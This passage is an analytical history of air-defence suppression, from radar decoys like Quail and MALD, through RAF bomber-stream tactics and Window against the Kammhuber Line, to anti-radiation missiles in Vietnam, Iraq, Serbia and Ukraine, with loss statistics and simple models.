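PALLADIUM needed a transmitter in view of each radar, but a bomber force crossing a whole country needs decoys that travel with it. The ADM-20 Quail, which entered service in 1960, was a small jet that a B-52 dropped from its bomb bay. It was 13 feet long, with a wingspan of 5.5 feet compared with the bomber's 185, but its onboard equipment gave it a similar radar image. It flew at the same speeds and heights as a B-52 and imitated its manoeuvres, according to Air Force Magazine's *Quail* (2003). A B-52 could carry four Quails as well as its normal bombs.

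With four Quails for every bomber, a defender who could not tell them apart would waste four shots in five. But the Quail had to match the bomber in every respect that the defender could observe, and keep matching it as radars and tactics changed. SAC was by then preparing its bombers to fly low. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* records that in 1963 the Air Force added a pressure-operated switch so that Quails could fly low too.

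In a 1972 test, American radar controllers correctly identified the B-52s 21 times out of 23, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also reports that a year earlier the commander of SAC had called Quail only slightly better than nothing. The Air Force may already have been working on a replacement, which would have given him a reason to be harsh. The test sample is small, and is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 72 and 99 per cent. The controllers presumably expected decoys, and Soviet crews in a nuclear attack would have had less time and more to fear from a mistake.

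The decoy game shows roughly how much this recognition helped. A crew that always radiates loses 2 points to every decoy. If the crew instead recognise both bombers and decoys correctly 21 times out of 23, and radiate only at what they take for a bomber, on average they lose about 0.17 points to a decoy and gain about 2.5 from a real bomber. Their response is still fixed, but the raider can no longer trigger it reliably. The Air Force nevertheless kept Quail until 1978.

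### Decoys over Iraq in 1991

In the opening attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used two kinds of decoy to make Iraqi crews switch on their radars. One was the ADM-141 TALD, a glider that the U.S. Navy developed from the Israeli Samson decoy. It weighed about 400 pounds and could glide up to 70 miles from a high-altitude launch, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2020). One version dropped chaff and others imitated an aircraft's radar echo. American forces launched more than 100 TALDs in the opening stages, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

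The other was the BQM-74C, a jet-powered target drone. The Air Force bought 44 and converted them into decoys, and a unit in Saudi Arabia launched them from the ground in an operation called Scathe Mean. Crews launched 37 of the 38 planned drones, mostly in groups of three and timed to arrive ahead of the second wave of attacks, according to dstorm.eu's *BQM-74*. Iraqi aircraft intercepted one group. The rest flew more than 500 km at 630 km/h, and those sent to Baghdad circled the city for up to 20 minutes. Iraqi radars searched for the drones, and strike aircraft waiting for their signals attacked the radars.

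Real bombers do not circle a defended city for 20 minutes, so a crew with time to think might have recognised the drones. The Iraqi crews first encountered them during an air raid, whereas the Quail decoy had been in service for 12 years when American controllers distinguished B-52s from the Quails beside them.

FAS also credits TALD with making Iraqi crews turn on their radars and reveal their positions. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C* goes further and states that the drones significantly reduced coalition losses. Neither account gives the number of radars that responded or of missiles that Iraqi crews fired at decoys, so they indicate that the decoys worked but not how often.

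Even a full count would not show how much the decoys contributed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Storm*, published that June, describes stealth aircraft, jamming, missiles and bombs all being used against the same network. An Iraqi crew might have switched on its radar because of a decoy, because jamming had blinded another radar, or because a neighbouring battery was under attack. Isolating the decoys' effect would have required comparing similar sectors with and without them, but commanders trying to protect their pilots had no reason to leave any sector without decoys.

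Scathe Mean could also have sent an unintended message. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015) points out that the launch unit was of a type normally equipped with nuclear-armed cruise missiles. An observer who recognised the unit but did not know about the drones might have feared that nuclear weapons were involved.

TALD is a glider and can only lose height, which limits what it can imitate. The Navy's later version, first flown in 1996, has a small jet engine and can approach low and fast before climbing sharply, as an attacking aircraft might.

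### MALD and its use by Ukraine

The current American decoy of this type is the ADM-160 MALD, or Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a small jet that weighs about 115 kg, follows a programmed route and can fly more than 900 km. It imitates the radar signature of an aircraft or cruise missile, and a later version, MALD-J, also carries a jammer. The basic decoy gives a radar crew false targets to track, while the jammer makes it harder for them to see anything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD)* gives a planned total of 3,000, of which 2,400 are jammers, and lists a contract for 250 in 2018.

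Ukraine has used the MALD decoy since at least May 2023. The War Zone's *Evidence Of ADM-160 Miniature Air-Launched Decoy Use By Ukraine Emerges* reported the first photograph of a wreck, from occupied Luhansk. Ukraine was still using the decoy in August 2025, when a Ukrainian video showed it under a Su-27 fighter, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Shows Off ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy On Su-27*.

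The pilot in that video said the decoys were there to "absorb the main blow of enemy air defenses" and to create electronic interference, according to SOFX's *Video Shows Ukraine's Su-27s Armed With US-Made MALD Decoys*. The claim about interference is puzzling because Kyiv Post had reported, after a find in December 2023, that every MALD seen in Ukraine was the older version without a jammer. Ukraine may have received the newer version since, or the pilot may have been speaking imprecisely.

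Ukrainian aircrews time their launches of MALD decoys to coincide with Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which carry the actual warheads. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Turns Su-27s Into Decoy Launchers With American MALD Missiles* quotes an airman saying that colleagues at another airfield program the cruise missiles at the same time. The tactic is partly saturation, but it becomes provocation when an air-defence crew fires at a decoy it could have ignored. Russia uses its much cheaper Gerbera drones in the same way against Ukrainian air-defence crews.

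The wrecks show that MALDs reached defended territory but reveal little about how Russian crews responded. A decoy has succeeded if a missile destroyed it, but one that ran out of fuel may have flown its whole route without provoking a response. Clear warhead damage on a wreck would at least show that a battery had fired. To work out how often the decoys succeed, an analyst would also need the launch records, which Ukraine has good reason to keep secret, and the Russian batteries' logs.

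## Wartime loss figures for RAF bomber streams against the German night-fighter line

The night air war over Germany produced the kind of counts that decoy operations lack, because RAF Bomber Command knew how many aircraft it sent on each raid and how many failed to return. From September 1941 its Operational Research Section, a group of scientists, compared raids to try to explain the losses. In May 1942 the bombers began to fly in a single dense column, the *bomber stream*, to exploit a rigid German system of night fighting, but by early 1944 German fighters were exploiting the stream.

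### How the Kammhuber Line worked

Bomber Command turned to night raids in April 1940, after losing up to half the aircraft in some daylight attacks. That July Josef Kammhuber took charge of the German night fighters, which at first depended on searchlights. O'Dell estimates in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that by October 1941 these fighters had shot down 325 aircraft with the help of searchlights and only about 50 under radar control. Kammhuber then extended radar control along a belt from Denmark to Paris, known as the Kammhuber Line.

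The line consisted of boxes about 20 miles wide. Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the official history of the Canadian air force, describes how an interception worked:

1. An early-warning radar called Freya detected the approaching bombers.
2. Two more precise radars, called Würzburgs, took over. One tracked a single bomber, and the other tracked a German fighter circling a beacon.
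3. Plotters projected the two positions onto a screen as coloured dots.
4. A controller radioed courses, speeds and heights to the fighter pilot until the fighter was slightly below the bomber and about a mile behind it.
5. The fighter's crew closed in by eye or, later, with their own radar. If they reached the edge of the box before they could attack, they had to return to the beacon and let the bomber go.

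Accounts differ on whether a controller could direct one fighter or two in a box. A box used one Würzburg radar to track the bomber and another to track the fighter, so it could run only one full interception at a time. Some boxes had a second fighter, and according to the Canadian history, its attack might begin before the first had ended. The controller could probably turn to the second fighter once the first crew had found their bomber and no longer needed directions.

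British intelligence had worked out most of this by May 1942. Commandos had captured most of a Würzburg at Bruneval in France that February, and the British monitored how the defences reacted to reconnaissance flights. They knew that a controller handled one interception at a time and that fighters rarely flew beyond the range of their ground radars. From this they deduced the size and boundaries of the boxes.

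### How many interceptions the line could make

A history of Bomber Command on the website Back to Normandy puts the limit at six potential interceptions an hour in each box. If there is always a fighter ready and a bomber in range, bombers that cross 20 boxes over five hours face up to 6 × 20 × 5 = 600 interception attempts, while bombers that cross four boxes in 90 minutes face at most 6 × 4 × 1.5 = 36.

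The figure of 600 exaggerates the danger to a small raid. If 200 bombers each crossed one box, and no fighter attacked the same bomber twice, there could be at most 200 attempts, which is still more than five times 36.

The limit does not rise with the number of bombers, so each additional bomber lowers the risk to the others. Thirty-six attempts amount to 18 per 100 aircraft against a stream of 200 bombers, but fewer than four per 100 against a stream of 1,000.

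The stream saturated the boxes it crossed, but it also depended on German fighters staying in their boxes. Fighters in boxes that the stream missed had nothing to attack. If Kammhuber had let them leave, the number of boxes on the route would no longer have limited the number of attacks.

### Collisions against fighters

Flying hundreds of bombers along one route in the dark made collisions more likely. The scientists had already recommended that at least 50 bombers an hour reach the target on dark nights and 80 in moonlight, which seemed a lot at the time. Bomber Command's chief, Arthur Harris, asked the scientists how many bombers would collide in a planned raid by 1,000 aircraft at a rate of 1,000 an hour.

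According to *Operational Research in the R.A.F.*, an official RAF history, scientists reasoned that the number of collisions per hour rises with the square of the number of bombers per hour. Ten times as many bombers would have 100 times as many collisions, so the risk to each bomber would rise tenfold. Because no collisions had been recorded on earlier raids, the scientists estimated an upper limit of one an hour at the new, higher density. They also expected falling bombs to hit about five aircraft an hour.

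Later studies put collision losses at no more than 0.2 per cent of sorties, and then at no more than 0.25 per cent from April 1944 to January 1945. Falling bombs accounted for at most another 0.1 per cent. Adding this to the higher collision limit gives 3.5 aircraft per 1,000 sorties, whereas Bomber Command's total losses in 1942 were 41 per 1,000, according to an RAF history on ibiblio. A denser stream was therefore worth the risk if it prevented even a small fraction of the other losses.

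The collision figures were uncertain because crews who collided over Germany seldom came back to report it. The scientists had to combine the number of damaged aircraft that returned with a theoretical collision rate and a guess at how many aircraft survived a collision. The scientists could check this guess late in 1944, when Allied armies held more of the ground under the bombers' routes. Of the aircraft that collided over enemy territory, 64 per cent went missing, which agreed well with the earlier estimates.

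429 Squadron's *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45* lists estimated causes for night losses from July 1942 onwards. It attributes 2,278 to fighters, 1,345 to flak (anti-aircraft guns) and 112 to non-enemy causes, mainly collisions. Another 2,072 have no known cause. Some of these were probably collisions too, but fighters destroyed far more bombers even if the true number of collisions was several times 112.

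### Cologne, 30/31 May 1942

Harris sent 1,047 bombers to Cologne, using instructors and trainees to reach that number. All had orders to fly the same route at the same speed, each in its own height band and time slot. Planners allowed 90 minutes for the raid, compared with four hours for a raid by 100 aircraft earlier in the war.

According to the Canadian history, the stream was no more than 20 miles wide and passed through eight boxes. O'Dell describes the tactic as routing the stream through a single box, but German controllers attempted 25 interceptions, more than one box could have handled. At six an hour, a box could have attempted only nine in 90 minutes, or 18 if the bombers also flew home through it. Eight boxes could in theory have attempted 72 in a single 90-minute passage, so the line achieved about a third of its maximum, and hundreds of German aircrew and radar operators had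 nothing to do.

Bomber Command lost 41 aircraft, or 3.9 per cent. Losses in the three successive waves were 4.8, 4.1 and 1.9 per cent, and the last wave was the densest. This fits the argument for concentration, but by then smoke and bombing had also disrupted the guns and searchlights around the city. About 100 other British aircraft were also attacking German night-fighter airfields near the route.

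The number of collisions was close to the forecast. The RAF history counts one aircraft lost to collision, while an account on Fred Vogels's website counts two, both in the same collision near Cologne. Vogels also reports Bomber Command's estimate that flak shot down 16 bombers over or near the city and fighters shot down four, and that fighters in the boxes caused most of the 19 losses elsewhere. That would mean at least 10 of the 25 controlled interceptions succeeded. The Canadian history instead concludes that flak was the main cause of that night's losses and says post-war evidence confirmed this. If so, the stream affected the overall loss rate less than the raid's fame suggests, because flak guns were not part of the box system.

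### How much the stream explains

Loss rates did not fall after Cologne. O'Dell gives these averages:

| Period | Loss rate | Changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 1941 | 3.5% | Germans still rely mainly on searchlights |
| Winter 1941–42 | 2.5% | |
| February to May 1942 | 3.7% | British introduce a new navigation aid and shorter raids |
| From June 1942 | about 5% | Bomber stream, light summer nights, more German airborne radar |
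| August to December 1942 | 4.5% | Germans jam the navigation aid |

The German defence was improving over the same period, so the higher losses after the stream was introduced do not show that the stream made matters worse. Serviceable night fighters rose from 132 in December 1941 to 371 in June 1943, and more of them carried radar. O'Dell attributes the rise to 3.7 per cent to the first deliveries of airborne radar in February 1942. This is doubtful because, according to the Canadian history, fighters with this radar did not score a victory until June 1942, apart from six successes during trials in 1941.

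Gee, a navigation aid that let crews find their position from radio signals sent from Britain, entered full use in March 1942. It made the stream practical, so its effect on losses is hard to separate from that of the stream. Before Cologne, Harris had also begun to compress raids into two hours or less. Raid size also affects the interception rate. The 25 interceptions at Cologne amount to 2.4 per 100 bombers, but the same number would have amounted to 12.5 per 100 in a raid of 200.

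Comparing similar raids gives better evidence. The Operational Research Section matched raids by target and weather, and found that losses fell as bombers flew closer together in space and time, especially on dark nights. Its study of navigators' logs in the autumn of 1942 also showed that fighters were more likely to intercept bombers in less concentrated raids. By this standard, Cologne was a modest success. Its loss rate was slightly higher than on earlier raids against the city, but lower than the average for clear, moonlit nights. A difference of one percentage point on a single raid could also be chance, since 41 losses in 1,047 sorties are consistent with an underlying rate of about 3 to 5 per cent.

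The bomber stream probably kept losses below what a stronger German defence would otherwise have inflicted. The published averages cannot show by how much, because Bomber Command did not send a comparable force by the old method on the same nights.

### Window at Hamburg

The boxes were also vulnerable to chaff, the metal strips that the British called *Window*. Each Würzburg radar had to track one aircraft precisely, and chaff could fill its screen with false echoes. A strip reflects best when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so the Würzburg's 53.5 cm wavelength called for strips of about 27 cm. Strips of that length could also disrupt the fighters' own radar, the Lichtenstein, because they were close to half its 61 cm wavelength.

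The British had understood the principle behind Window for several years but held back because they feared that the Germans would copy it and use it against British radars. The Germans had discovered it too and held back for the same reason. In 1942 Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, banned work on countermeasures in case the secret leaked. After British engineers modified their own radars to reduce the effect, Churchill authorised the use of Window from July 1943.

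On the night of 24/25 July, 746 bombers dropped 92 million strips during a raid on Hamburg. Freeman Dyson, then a new member of the Operational Research Section, later recalled that one man in each bomber pushed a packet down a chute every minute (Isegoria, *Between Night Fighters and Collisions*, 2009). The radar echoes resembled those of 11,000 bombers. The British had stopped jamming German radio that night to listen to the controllers, who sounded panicked. Searchlights that depended on the Würzburg radars swept the sky aimlessly.

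Bomber Command lost 11 aircraft, 1.5 per cent of the force. It had lost 7.2 per cent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier, a rate that would have meant about 54 losses this time. Window does not account for all of the difference, because the 1943 raids were denser and more of the bombers had four engines (978 of the 1,153 available in July 1943, compared with 88 of 802 in January 1942). But the sudden confusion on the ground is strong evidence that Window helped reduce losses.

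Over the next three raids on Hamburg, all within ten days, losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent.

### Fighters leave their boxes

The Germans were already testing an alternative called *Wilde Sau* ("wild boar"), in which single-engined fighters hunted over the target by the light of searchlights and fires. The pilots did not need a controller to track an individual bomber for them. A later chapter of the Government of Canada history dates the first trials to the British campaign against the Ruhr in the spring of 1943, before the British used Window. After Hamburg, Kammhuber lost his command and the Germans expanded these methods.

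*Zahme Sau* ("tame boar") was better suited to long pursuits. Ground stations broadcast a running commentary on the stream's position, and twin-engined fighters flew into it to look for targets. Window hid individual bombers, but the cloud of radar echoes showed the stream's route. German fighters first used the method in strength on 17/18 August 1943, against a raid on the rocket research site at Peenemünde, and the British lost 7 per cent of the force.

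The number of boxes no longer limited the number of attacks. If 200 fighters reached the stream and each found one bomber, they could make 200 attacks, whereas fighters in four boxes could make only 36 in 90 minutes. The stream was also easy to follow. At 30 aircraft a minute, the rate planners aimed for over the target after Hamburg, 800 bombers would take nearly 27 minutes to pass and, at a cruising speed of 220 miles an hour, would form a column almost 100 miles long.

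The bombers' own radar transmissions made them even easier to find. Many carried H2S, a ground-mapping radar, and crews often left it on for the whole flight. German fighters could detect it from up to 60 miles away with a receiver called Naxos, and another receiver, Flensburg, picked up the bombers' tail-warning radar. On at least one occasion, German stations were tracking the stream when it was only 40 miles from the British coast. By early 1944, most night fighters also had a new radar, SN-2, which used a frequency that Window did not affect.

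Average losses over Germany rose from 4.1 per cent in November 1943 to 6.3 per cent in January 1944. RAF studies had concluded that losses of 5 per cent over three months would unacceptably reduce a bomber force's effectiveness. At that rate, a crew has about a one in five chance of surviving 30 raids. In February, the RAF lost 78 of 823 aircraft, or 9.5 per cent, in a raid on Leipzig.

The scientists still defended concentration. They argued that scattered bombers would again be easy targets for controlled fighters, and calculated that these would shoot down about as many as the free-ranging fighters were. They wanted more compact streams, but had worried for some time that the raids were "stereotyped", and had proposed splitting the bombers into smaller forces or sending them by two widely separated routes. They also recommended more diversions and an end to the flares that marked turning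 points, because they thought the flares helped the Germans more than the bombers.

Headquarters saw the value of these ideas but did not want to change until it was satisfied that the old tactics had failed. The scientists' methods also added to the delay. They plotted each raid on a map and studied intercepted German radio traffic, but until early 1944 they did not draw the fighters' movements on the same map. According to the RAF history, they would probably have found the cause of the losses sooner if they had done this earlier.

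### Nuremberg, 30/31 March 1944

Harris ordered the new tactics early in 1944, but Bomber Command did not follow them when it sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg at the end of March. The Bomber Command Museum of Canada's *Significant Operations* explains that planners expected high cloud to shield the bombers from moonlight on the way out. A weather aircraft reported that this cloud was unlikely, but headquarters did not cancel the raid.

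The German controller ignored the diversions and gathered the fighters at two radio beacons, according to the campaign diary reproduced in 115 Squadron RAF's *30/31 March 1944*. The bombers' route to Nuremberg passed between the beacons. The first fighters attacked just before the bombers reached the Belgian border, and the fighting continued in moonlight for an hour. Bomber Command lost 95 aircraft, 82 of them on the way out and near the target. The total was 11.9 per cent of the force and the Command's largest loss of the war. The RAF Museum's *Target map for Nuremburg, 1944* gives 108, probably because it includes aircraft that crashed in Britain. Antonello (2010) notes that most of the bombs fell around Schweinfurt, 50 miles from the target. They did little damage there.

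The Nuremberg raid shows how badly a single long stream could suffer once fighters found it early, but it is weaker evidence that the Germans had predicted the route. According to the campaign diary, the beacons only "happened to be" astride it, and moonlight and the bombers' condensation trails helped the fighters see their targets. Four nights earlier, a raid on Essen, helped by diversions, had lost only 1.3 per cent of its aircraft.

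Scattering the bombers was also dangerous. On 24/25 March strong winds had broken up the stream and its cloud of Window on the way to Berlin. O'Dell attributes 50 of the 72 aircraft losses to radar-guided flak, which could now pick out single bombers.

After the Nuremberg raid, Bomber Command used several smaller forces, more diversions and, later, heavier jamming, and its loss rate fell. The Allied landings in France and German fuel shortages also contributed to the fall. A concentrated force could still suffer heavy losses when it stopped moving. On the night of 3/4 May 1944, bombers had to wait in moonlight around a fixed point in France for their orders to attack, and the IBCC Digital Archive's *Bomber Command report on night operations* attributes most of that night's losses to the delay.

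A raid on Bochum that November better shows the danger of repeating a route. Because of cloud over France, planners used the old approach across the North Sea, which took the bombers over a long stretch of Germany. German radio intelligence detected them while they were assembling off the English coast, and fighters joined the stream on the way to the target. Bomber Command's analysts had believed that the German night defence was by then too disorganised to do this. The Government of Canada history gives the loss as 28 of 749 aircraft, or 3.7 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent on three raids a few weeks earlier.

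## Wartime loss figures for anti-radiation missiles against radar crews, from Vietnam to Ukraine

German night fighters found British bombers partly by homing on the bombers' own radar. Over North Vietnam, the Americans used the same idea against ground radars, and the air-defence missile crews responded by transmitting less. Both sides counted the results, but each can count a radar that goes quiet as a success, because the attacker's aircraft fly past safely and the defender's battery survives.

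### The Wild Weasel method

On 24 July 1965 an SA-2 missile shot down an American F-4 fighter and damaged three others. American reconnaissance had watched the first missile sites being built since April, but Werrell writes that Washington would not let the airmen attack them, and that one senior official thought the missiles were a bluff. Three days after the loss, 46 fighter-bombers attacked two sites. They hit the wrong targets, according to a CIA report, and five aircraft were lost, two of them in a collision.

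A battery could move within hours, so a photograph of a site soon went out of date. A transmitting radar reveals where it is now. In November 1965 the U.S. Air Force began to fly two-seat F-100 fighters, code-named Wild Weasel, with receivers that detected an SA-2 radar and indicated its location. A typical mission went like this:

1. The Wild Weasel and several F-105 fighter-bombers flew into the missile zone about five minutes ahead of the main force.
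2. A missile crew saw a target and switched on their guidance radar.
3. The Wild Weasel followed the signal to the battery.
4. The aircraft attacked the radar, at first with guns and rockets, as From Balloons to Drones describes, and later with anti-radiation missiles.

A North Vietnamese missile crew could fire at a Wild Weasel and reveal its own position, or stay silent and let the main force through. The threat alone was often enough to keep crews silent. According to the Australian defence magazine ADBR, they switched off their radars when they merely believed Wild Weasels were nearby.

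Unlike simple bait, the threat of an anti-radiation missile works even against a crew who know exactly what the attacker is doing, because it makes every transmission more dangerous.

### Why a missile could miss a silent radar

The Shrike missile, in use from the spring of 1966, let the hunters attack from farther away, but only if the radar kept transmitting.

Suppose an anti-radiation missile averages 600 metres a second and an aircraft fires it from 30 km away just as the radar comes on. The flight takes 50 seconds. If the crew transmit for only 20 seconds, the missile still has 18 km to go when the signal disappears. A one-degree course error at that moment is enough to make it miss by more than 300 m.

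The Standard ARM, the longer-range missile introduced in March 1968, was large and unreliable, which limited its use. Firing from farther away keeps the aircraft safer but gives the radar crew more time to switch off the radar.

The later High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) reduces the problem because it keeps flying towards the radar's last known position after the signal stops, and is fast enough to arrive before a mobile radar can leave, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dealing With Air Defenses*. The stored position still has to be accurate. In the example above, an error of a tenth of a degree would produce a miss of about 31 m. HARM's small warhead can destroy a radar vehicle but not the launchers and other vehicles around it, so a battery might return to action with a replacement radar.

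### Vietnam, 1965 to 1972

North Vietnamese crews learned to transmit briefly and to coordinate several radars. The share of Shrike missiles that achieved a kill fell from 28 per cent in 1966 to 18 per cent in the first quarter of 1967. That autumn some SA-2 crews began to aim by eye. This made American jamming useless against them, but the method worked only in clear weather.

By December 1972 crews were steering their missiles by radar for only the last five to ten seconds before impact. An anti-radiation missile flying at 600 metres a second covers 6 km in ten seconds, so an aircraft farther away than that could not hit the radar while it was still transmitting unless it had fired before the radar came on. Some batteries also guided their missiles with an anti-aircraft gun radar that American aircraft could not at first detect or jam.

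American intelligence credited one site near Hanoi, VN 549, with five to nine of the 15 B-52s lost in December 1972. American aircraft fired at least nine Shrike and two Standard ARM anti-radiation missiles at the site, but it survived. On 27 December, briefers told bomber crews to fly well clear of it. When the campaign ended, intelligence judged that two of the sites attacked were half destroyed and eight were undamaged, and could not assess three more. By then the North Vietnamese defence was almost helpless anyway because it had run out of missiles.

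By the usual American measure, the missile crews had been losing since 1965. The 18 or so SA-2s that they fired for each aircraft shot down in 1965 became 35 in 1966, 57 in 1967 and 107 in 1968. But over the same years the number of missile battalions grew from one to between 35 and 40, and they fired many more missiles. Dividing Werrell's monthly firings by these ratios gives a rough estimate of how many aircraft the Americans were losing to them:

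| Period | SA-2s fired per month | SA-2s per aircraft lost | Aircraft lost per month (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 months, from July 1965 | 30 | 18 to 35 | 1 to 2 |
| July 1966 to October 1967 | 270 | 35 to 57 | 5 to 8 |
| October 1967 to March 1968 | 220 | 57 to 107 | 2 to 4 |

The average missile became steadily less effective, but the missile force was shooting down several times as many aircraft in 1967 as at the start. The estimate agrees with the recorded total of 115 to 128 aircraft shot down up to the end of March 1968.

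The Wild Weasels were only one reason the average SA-2 became less effective. Pilots had learned to dive towards an approaching missile and then pull up so sharply that it could not follow. From January 1967 fighters also carried jamming pods. An Air Force officer estimated that electronic countermeasures reduced American losses by 25 per cent, while a Navy officer put the figure at 80 per cent. The gap between these estimates suggests that nobody could separate the causes.

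A surface-to-air missile could also help the defence without hitting anything. The SA-2 forced aircraft down to heights where guns could reach them, and guns caused 66 per cent of American losses over North Vietnam. The missiles tied up aircraft as well. Of the 9,315 sorties the Air Force flew against the North from April to October 1972, only 2,346 directly attacked enemy installations. The rest flew in support, and suppressing the missiles was one of their main tasks.

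### Iraq, 1991

Anti-radiation missiles played a part in Israel's 1982 attack on the Syrian batteries, but the next large set of figures comes from the Gulf War. Before the war, some coalition aircraft pretended to enter Iraqi airspace while others listened for radar signals. Iraqi crews repeatedly switched on their radars, according to Australian Aviation, which helped the coalition map the network. On the first night of the war, drones and decoys provoked the crews into switching on their radars again, and coalition aircraft were ready to fire HARMs at them.

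The RAND analyst Benjamin Lambeth (2002) reports in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (SEAD stands for suppression of enemy air defences) that coalition sensors recorded nearly 100 radar emissions in the first four hours of the 1991 Gulf War, and that aircraft fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24. By the sixth day, emissions from Iraqi missile, gun and early-warning radars had fallen by 95 per cent.

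The size of the fall in radar emissions depends on when the count starts. Decoys were prompting crews to transmit on the first night, so a count starting then would have shown some drop even without the HARMs. The coalition was also bombing the command centres that told batteries when to expect a target, which may have reduced emissions too.

The official American study of the air war, the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), puts HARM's success rate at 25 to 30 per cent. Its analysts counted a kill whenever a fire-control radar went off the air for some time after a HARM shot. That count would have included undamaged radars that crews had switched off as well as destroyed ones, so the share of HARMs that destroyed their target was probably below 25 to 30 per cent, perhaps well below.

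The survey's real test is coalition aircraft losses. Radar-guided missiles shot down or damaged eight fixed-wing aircraft in the first six days of the war and five in the remaining 37. The daily rate fell by about 90 per cent, close to the fall in radar emissions. Radar-guided missiles accounted for only 13 of the 86 coalition fixed-wing aircraft lost or damaged in combat in the whole war.

Iraqi crews kept firing, launching nearly 480 radar-guided missiles in the last four weeks, but coalition aircrews judged that only about 15 per cent were under guidance. Crews often "just shot the missiles in the air", according to an American quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. One of these unguided missiles hit an aircraft.

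With the radars silent, radar-guided missiles were no longer much of a threat to coalition aircraft over Iraq. The aircraft could therefore fly above most of the guns and small heat-seeking missiles, whereas in Vietnam radar-guided missiles had pushed aircraft down towards the guns. Unguided bombs were less accurate from high altitude, but commanders accepted this in exchange for fewer losses.

After the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. Lambeth writes that Iraqi crews developed and tested survival tactics there that Serbian crews later used against NATO, but gives no figures for radar activity in the zones. If Lambeth is right, Iraqi crews learned to limit their radar use from the first nights of the war, and the Serbian crews NATO faced eight years later already knew to do the same.

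### Serbia, 1999

At the start of NATO's 78-day air campaign, Serbia had three battalions of SA-2s, 16 of SA-3s and about 25 batteries of mobile SA-6s, according to the American military's media service, DVIDS. Many of the SA-3 and SA-6 units left their garrisons before the first strikes. Crews kept their radars off most of the time. Lambeth quotes an American commander as saying that they would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down.

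NATO was prepared for a fight like the one over Iraq. Its air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, later said that it gradually dawned on his side that the Serbs wanted to survive rather than be "willing to die to shoot down an airplane". Lambeth's figures support either side's claim to have done well:

| Measure | Result | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| NATO aircraft lost to missiles | 2 | NATO |
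| Serbian missiles fired per aircraft shot down | more than 400 | NATO |
| SA-6 batteries that NATO could confirm destroyed | 3 of about 25 | Serbia |
| NATO anti-radiation missiles fired per confirmed SA-6 battery | about 248 | Serbia |

The two losses were an F-117 stealth aircraft and an F-16. The last row divides at least 743 HARMs by three batteries, which understates HARM's effectiveness. Some HARMs were aimed at SA-3s and early-warning radars, and a HARM that destroyed a radar could leave the rest of its battery intact. The confirmed total also dates from the last week of the campaign, and NATO may have destroyed others it could not confirm.

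The figure of 400 missiles per aircraft also needs care, because the total of more than 800 included 124 shoulder-fired missiles, which need no radar, and some missiles that the Serbs fired at drones. Crews launched most of the missiles from fixed batteries without radar guidance. The SA-6 crews moved after firing, but Air Force Materiel Command credits them with no kills from 477 missiles.

Pilots' reports understated the danger from surface-to-air missiles. When a battery fired a guided missile, ten nearby pilots might each report it as unguided, while only the pilot it was following reported it as guided. NATO leaders at first concluded that most of the missiles were unguided. After analysts removed the duplicate reports, they found that perhaps a third had been guided. The estimate that 15 per cent of missiles were guided in Iraq also came from aircrew reports. Analysts telephoned units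 to settle doubtful cases, but the true share might still have been higher.

HARM had several weaknesses against the Serbian system. Buried cables and other links let a radar in the north pass warnings to weapons in the south, which had no active radar nearby for a HARM to target. According to one report cited by Lambeth, the F-16s carrying HARMs could not detect a launch and fire back before the Serbian missile reached its target, so the pilot under attack had to escape without their help, even if a HARM might later hit the battery.

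More than half of the HARMs were therefore pre-emptive shots, fired towards a suspected battery before its radar came on so that the missile would already be in the air if the crew started to transmit. If the crew kept the radar off, the missile hit nothing. It may still have deterred them from transmitting, an effect that kill counts omit, but it was wasted if they had not planned to transmit anyway.

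NATO sometimes forced battery crews to turn on their own radars by jamming the early-warning radars that alerted them. Crews responded by transmitting even less. Lambeth also mentions reports that American operators planted false targets in the Serbian air-defence computers, which may explain some of the inactivity.

A silent battery could still hamper NATO. NATO kept its U-2 spy planes and radar surveillance aircraft out of reach of the SA-3s and SA-6s, in less useful positions. It flew more suppression sorties than usual, and it could not simply reassign its newest HARM-carrying F-16s to bombing, because they could not guide precision bombs at night by themselves. Most NATO fighters stayed above 15,000 feet, although Lambeth attributes this mainly to guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

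### When silence pays

How long the war lasts affects whether a crew should take risks. Let *a* be the average number of aircraft a battery shoots down per night and *d* the chance that it is destroyed that night. Over *n* nights it can expect to shoot down *a*[1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ]/*d* aircraft. The invented figures below compare a bold crew with a cautious one.

| | Bold crew | Cautious crew |
|---|---|---|
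| Aircraft shot down per night (*a*) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of being destroyed per night (*d*) | 10% | 0.2% |
| Expected aircraft shot down in 10 nights | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Expected aircraft shot down in 78 nights | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Chance of surviving 78 nights | less than 0.1% | 86% |

In a ten-night war, the bold crew shoot down more than six times as many aircraft as the cautious crew. Over 78 nights, the cautious crew almost catch up, and they probably still have a battery at the end. An attacker who counted only the first ten nights would conclude that suppression had worked very well.

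The calculation leaves out the damage that bombing does while a cautious crew waits. Lambeth argues that Serbian crews could wait because NATO had trouble finding the Serbian army. If NATO had been killing soldiers in large numbers, the army's leaders would have demanded a more aggressive air defence. NATO would then have destroyed more batteries, but would probably also have lost more aircraft. So the figure of three SA-6 batteries confirmed destroyed partly reflects how little NATO could hurt the forces the batteries were there to protect.

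### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine began firing HARMs from its Soviet-designed fighters in 2022. That September, The National (2022) described "almost a reversal of who controls the skies" and quoted an analyst who said Russian crews were switching their radars off and moving them around. This account again used the attacker's measure, treating radar silence as proof of success.

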